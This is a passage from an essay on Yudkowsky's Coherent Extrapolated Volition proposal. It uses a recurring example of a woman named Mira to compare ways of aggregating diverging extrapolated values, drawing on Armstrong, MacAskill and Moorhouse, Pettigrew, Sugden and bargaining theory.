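- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact. Village Mira would learn what is in the file about the tannery.
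- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" takes account of people's wish to be different. Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.
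- "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should predict how people would develop in one another's company, not alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" limits what the AI may act on. If the future depends on a decision that people have not made and nobody can predict, the AI should wait for them to make it.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" is about agreement between people. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might cancel out a weak, confused one among 60 per cent.
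- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude some of their own desires. Fred might not want his hatred to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to produce some agreement, because many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which more knowledge and better thinking would correct. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while goodwill adds up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, both loved everyone, so their wishes support each other. He accepts, however, that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

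None of the clauses specifies whether Mira should read theology before or after she lives in a city. They do avoid the circularity of defining wisdom as whatever a wiser Mira would count as wisdom. Yudkowsky would first ask what Mira would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask a Mira who was wiser by that definition, and so on. This gives the process a definite starting point, Mira as she is now, but village Mira and city Mira would start with different ideas of wisdom and might never reach the same one.

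Extrapolating from newborn Mira, who is the same in both lives, would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky suspects that extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes in isolation might not lead to an ordinary adult. The idea that babies should become ordinary humans comes from their genes and their parents, not from anything in their own minds.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. One is spread, which is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread, whether the uncertainty comes from true randomness, missing facts or a calculation too hard to carry out.

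Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, a man might complain if he didn't get a banana, but not want it if he did.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Village Mira is only a short distance from giving up her hatred of the people across the river, but she may be much further from giving up her view of what a daughter owes her parents.

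Path dependence shows up as spread in the predicted outcomes. Suppose again that village Mira would end up devout only if she read theology before moving to the city. If both orders are equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that she ends up devout. But an AI that always simulated the reading first would predict with certainty that she would. Yudkowsky intends the AI to work out the result in more than one way and measure the spread. For this to reveal path dependence, the AI would have to vary the order of Mira's experiences as well as the facts it was unsure about.

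He adds that the AI may be able to predict a whole population better than any one person. If each of a million people has an 80 per cent chance of reaching some view on reflection, independently of the others, the share who reach it will almost certainly be between 79.8 and 80.2 per cent. This example assumes that people reflect independently, but under the clause about growing up together they would influence one another. In the Music Lab experiment, such influence made different songs popular in different groups. If reflection works similarly, humanity as a whole could have several endpoints.

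### When the extrapolation does not converge

When the possible endpoints are widely spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open and to require more agreement before making something happen than before preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we already have.

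Under this rule, the AI might stop village Mira from selling the family's land if there were a fair chance that she would bitterly regret it, though it would not sell the land for her just because there was an equal chance that she would be glad. But preventing one thing often causes another. If Mira can't sell the land, she can't afford to move, and another ten years in the village may determine which endpoint she reaches.

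If spread and muddle make the result too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky would let it try a few variations first, such as extrapolating further or applying its steps in a different order. He wants very few, so that nobody can keep trying variations until they get an answer they like. But if two orders would each lead to agreement, on different things, the outcome would depend on which order the AI tried first.

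Yudkowsky later clarified that "coherent" means the AI should act on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, and that the whole need not be coherent. He also said that if different paths lead to different stable results, called attractors, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them itself. This would apply to Mira even if she were the only person the AI served.

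The 2004 text is provisional. Yudkowsky noted in the essay that part of it had become obsolete within two days. He had been confusing a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he decided that the rules about agreement and influence belonged mainly to the description. He reasoned that if the initial procedure required compromise, people might be unable to remove that requirement without another compromise. He also wrote that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

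### Whether to seek agreement first

Stuart Armstrong thinks extrapolation could make agreement harder. In *CEV* (2014), he points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies are a better guide to how they vote, and a better guide still to how they would redesign the universe with complete power. At that scale, he says, one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. He therefore suggests working out what people jointly want before extrapolating.

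Forethought's essay on convergence, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, supports part of this argument. People who care only about pleasure and people who care only about satisfying preferences agree that health is good, but advanced technology would let them pursue their separate aims much more precisely. A life with as much pleasure as possible might be a state of bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the second group might think was worse than an ordinary life.

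A commenter on Armstrong's article argues that the AI should predict how people would respond to concrete situations if they were living in them, not ask them to describe their ideal universe. A Marxist might design a hell in theory but reject it after living there for a week. This approach could reduce the problem, but it makes the result depend even more on which experiences the AI simulates and in what order.

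Seeking agreement first also has a drawback, since people may agree only because they share a mistake. If everyone in Mira's village believes the story about the poisoned well, their joint volition will include hostility towards the people across the river. Later extrapolation might remove the hostility, but only if the rules for combining the villagers' wishes had not already committed the village to acting on it.

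### One decision and five rules

Sometimes we can't wait for people's values to converge. Suppose village Mira's mother needs constant care, and Mira asks an adviser who can foresee three of her possible endpoints. Devout Mira read theology and then lived in the city, unbelieving Mira did so in the opposite order, and strict Mira learned about the city without leaving the village. Each rates Mira's options from 0 to 10, and for now we assume a point means the same to all three.

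| Endpoint | P: nurse her mother herself | Q: pay a carer to come to the house | R: use a nursing home and open a shop in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unbelieving | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 0 |

One rule is to act only on what all the endpoints agree about. If another agency offered the same carer at a higher price, and the three endpoints rated that option at 6, 6 and 1, they would all prefer Q to it. The adviser could rule it out without comparing the endpoints' scales. But the endpoints disagree about every choice between P, Q and R, so the rule doesn't help the adviser choose among those three. Mira would probably keep doing whatever she was already doing, even if two of the endpoints thought it was a disaster.

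The adviser could instead take a weighted average. With equal weights, P scores (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or 6.67, while Q scores 5.33 and R scores 3.33. But perhaps devout Mira and strict Mira are two versions of the same religious outlook and should share half the weight. If they get 1/4 each and unbelieving Mira gets 1/2, Q wins with 5.75, while P and R score 5 each. R would win if unbelieving Mira's weight were above 0.6 and the other two shared the rest equally.

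Asking the Mira at each endpoint how to weight the endpoints would only repeat the disagreement. Devout Mira and strict Mira would favour weights that lead to P, and unbelieving Mira would favour weights that lead to R. Weighting each endpoint by how likely Mira is to reach it doesn't settle the matter either. Living in the village makes some paths more likely than others, but that alone doesn't explain why their endpoints should have more authority.

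A more cautious adviser might choose the option with the best worst case. The lowest rating is 0 for P, 2 for Q and 0 for R, so the adviser would choose Q, without needing any weights. However, a single low rating can change the result, even if it comes from a very unlikely endpoint. Suppose Mira also had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint where she would rate P, Q and R at 5, 0 and 5. The lowest rating would then be 0 for all three options, and Q would lose its advantage.

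Staying close to Mira's present values also avoids explicit weights. If she now rates the options at 8, 6 and 1, her ratings differ from devout Mira's by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points in total, from strict Mira's by 7 and from unbelieving Mira's by 18. She would follow the nearest endpoint, devout Mira, and choose P. If city Mira faced a similar choice and could reach the same endpoints, but currently rated the options at 1, 6 and 8, she would be nearest to unbelieving Mira and would choose R. The rule favours changes that Mira can understand, but it makes the choice between endpoints depend on her upbringing.

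The remaining rule is to keep her options open. Suppose Mira is equally likely to reach each endpoint, and in a year she will know which one she is heading for. She could then choose an option rated 10 at that endpoint. Her best option now is P, which has an average rating of 6.67, so waiting would be worthwhile if the loss from the delay were less than 3.33 points.

But her mother may not live another year, and the savings that would pay for the shop may run out. The year could also influence which endpoint Mira reaches. She may become more attached to nursing her mother as a way of life if she spends the year doing it, and less attached if she spends it working to pay a carer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own proposal when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

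### Giving weight to past and future selves

People face a version of this problem whenever they expect their own values to change. Pettigrew (2018) proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that they should choose by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, where a utility is a number for how strongly a self values an outcome.

In his main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would give police work a 10. If she took the conservation job, her values would stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5, so she should join the police if α is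 less than 5/7.

These sums make sense only if both selves use the same scale. For example, doubling unbelieving Mira's ratings to 0, 14 and 20 would make Q win by 7.67 to 6.67, even with equal weights. This has the same effect as doubling her weight.

A simple solution would be to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse things that could happen. Each new horror becomes the worst outcome and scores 0, which raises the score of everything between it and the best outcome. Michael's utility for a lemon ice cream would therefore rise every time he imagined something worse.

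Pettigrew prefers to compare differences. Suppose Mira used to rate a harvest feast at 10 and nursing her mother at 8. She now values nursing less, and says the drop equals the old gap between the two, so nursing is now a 6 on her old scale. A similar judgement about another outcome would fix the rest of her new scale.

To make these judgements, Mira has to remember what she used to value. Devout Mira and unbelieving Mira are alternatives, so neither can remember having the other's values. Pettigrew's method also averages only the selves within a single possible life, and uses probabilities to handle uncertainty about which life the person will have. Averaging Mira's rival endpoints would require extending the method and finding another way to compare their scales.

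Even with a common scale, the result of averaging can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this problem, which Matthias Hild identified, with two people deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would rate a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure it is about the president. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure it is a drama. Both rate staying at home at 0.

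Each of them expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from the film, so averaging their expectations suggests they should go. But if we average their ratings of each kind of film separately, both kinds score (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew proposes describing the possibilities in enough detail that no further detail would change any self's ratings, and only then averaging. For Mira, this means including everything that any of her past, present or possible future selves cares about.

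The biggest difficulty is still choosing the weights, which is the subject of the second half of Pettigrew's book. Aneri's decision depends on whether her present self deserves more than 5/7 of the weight, and her opinion about that might also change if she joined the police.

### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Sugden (2005) argues in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* that people can value the opportunity to act on their preferences even when those preferences are unstable. In his example, Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. He likes risk enough to want the ticket when he is unhappy, but would rather have the £9 when he is happy. He is equally likely to be in either mood each time and can't predict which.

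Suppose Joe is unhappy today and buys the ticket. If he is happy tomorrow, he will sell it and lose £2. Unhappy Joe assigns a utility of −1 to buying and selling, 0 to never buying, and 2 to keeping the ticket. Happy Joe assigns the same three outcomes −1, 0 and −2. Unhappy Joe would like a rule against selling, and happy Joe would like a rule against buying. With equal weights, either rule scores 0 and leaving Joe free scores −0.5. Whatever the weights, at least one of the rules scores higher than leaving him free.

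Sugden nevertheless thinks that Joe could reasonably want to be free. Joe wanted to buy the ticket and bought it, then wanted to sell it and sold it. He is the same person throughout, and he doesn't have to disown either choice. He may value being able to do what he wants when he wants it, and this judgement can be stable even though his attitude to risk changes.

A critic might say that merely wanting something is no reason to get it. Sugden replies that he is asking what people value from their own point of view. If many people value this kind of freedom after thinking about it, they don't need a further reason.

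His account lets us compare sets of options without weights or a common scale. A new option adds nothing if, whichever preferences the person might have, she would rank it below something she could already choose. Offering Mira the same carer at a higher price would therefore not improve her options, but adding the nursing home and the shop would, because unbelieving Mira would want them.

Opportunity is less helpful when one choice rules out others. If Mira spends the savings on a shop, she can't use them to pay a carer, and somebody has to decide which opportunity is worth keeping. Opportunity also gives no direct answer when a person can't choose for herself. Sugden also accepts that people may sometimes want limits on their own freedom, such as laws that stop them from making serious decisions while drunk. But Mira's endpoints might disagree about when such limits should apply. Devout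 Mira might see the wish to open a shop as a temptation she should have had help to resist, while unbelieving Mira might see it as sensible.

### Bargaining without agreement

People with different values can sometimes trade or compromise instead of agreeing about what is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection will make people's values converge, even if advanced AI lets each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. They think the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible one is for some people to converge at least partly and then trade or compromise with others, though this would work only under the right conditions.

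For example, suppose Mira and her neighbour Tomas disagree about two village rules. Mira wants to make adult children house their parents and to keep cattle on the common land. Tomas opposes both. Getting her way about parents is worth 9 to Mira and getting her way about cattle is worth 2, while for Tomas the numbers are 2 and 9. If a coin toss decided who set both rules, each could expect (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5. If they agree that Mira will decide about parents and Tomas about cattle, each gets 9. Neither has changed their mind, and nobody has to compare Mira's points with Tomas's.

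This works because they care most about different things. If both cared mainly about the duty to parents, they would have much less to trade. The outcome also depends on what each side could do without a deal, so someone who owns most of the land can get better terms than someone who owns none. Bargaining can also reward threats. Tomas might threaten to burn down houses if he could profit from the threat, even if he had no wish to see them burn. And people who make permanent bargains before they have reflected may give away what they would later have valued most.

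Mira's own endpoints can't bargain in this way. Devout Mira has nothing to offer unbelieving Mira, since at most one of them will exist. An adviser could imagine the deal they would make if they met, but would first have to decide how much bargaining power each should have. That decision is as hard to justify as a choice of weights.
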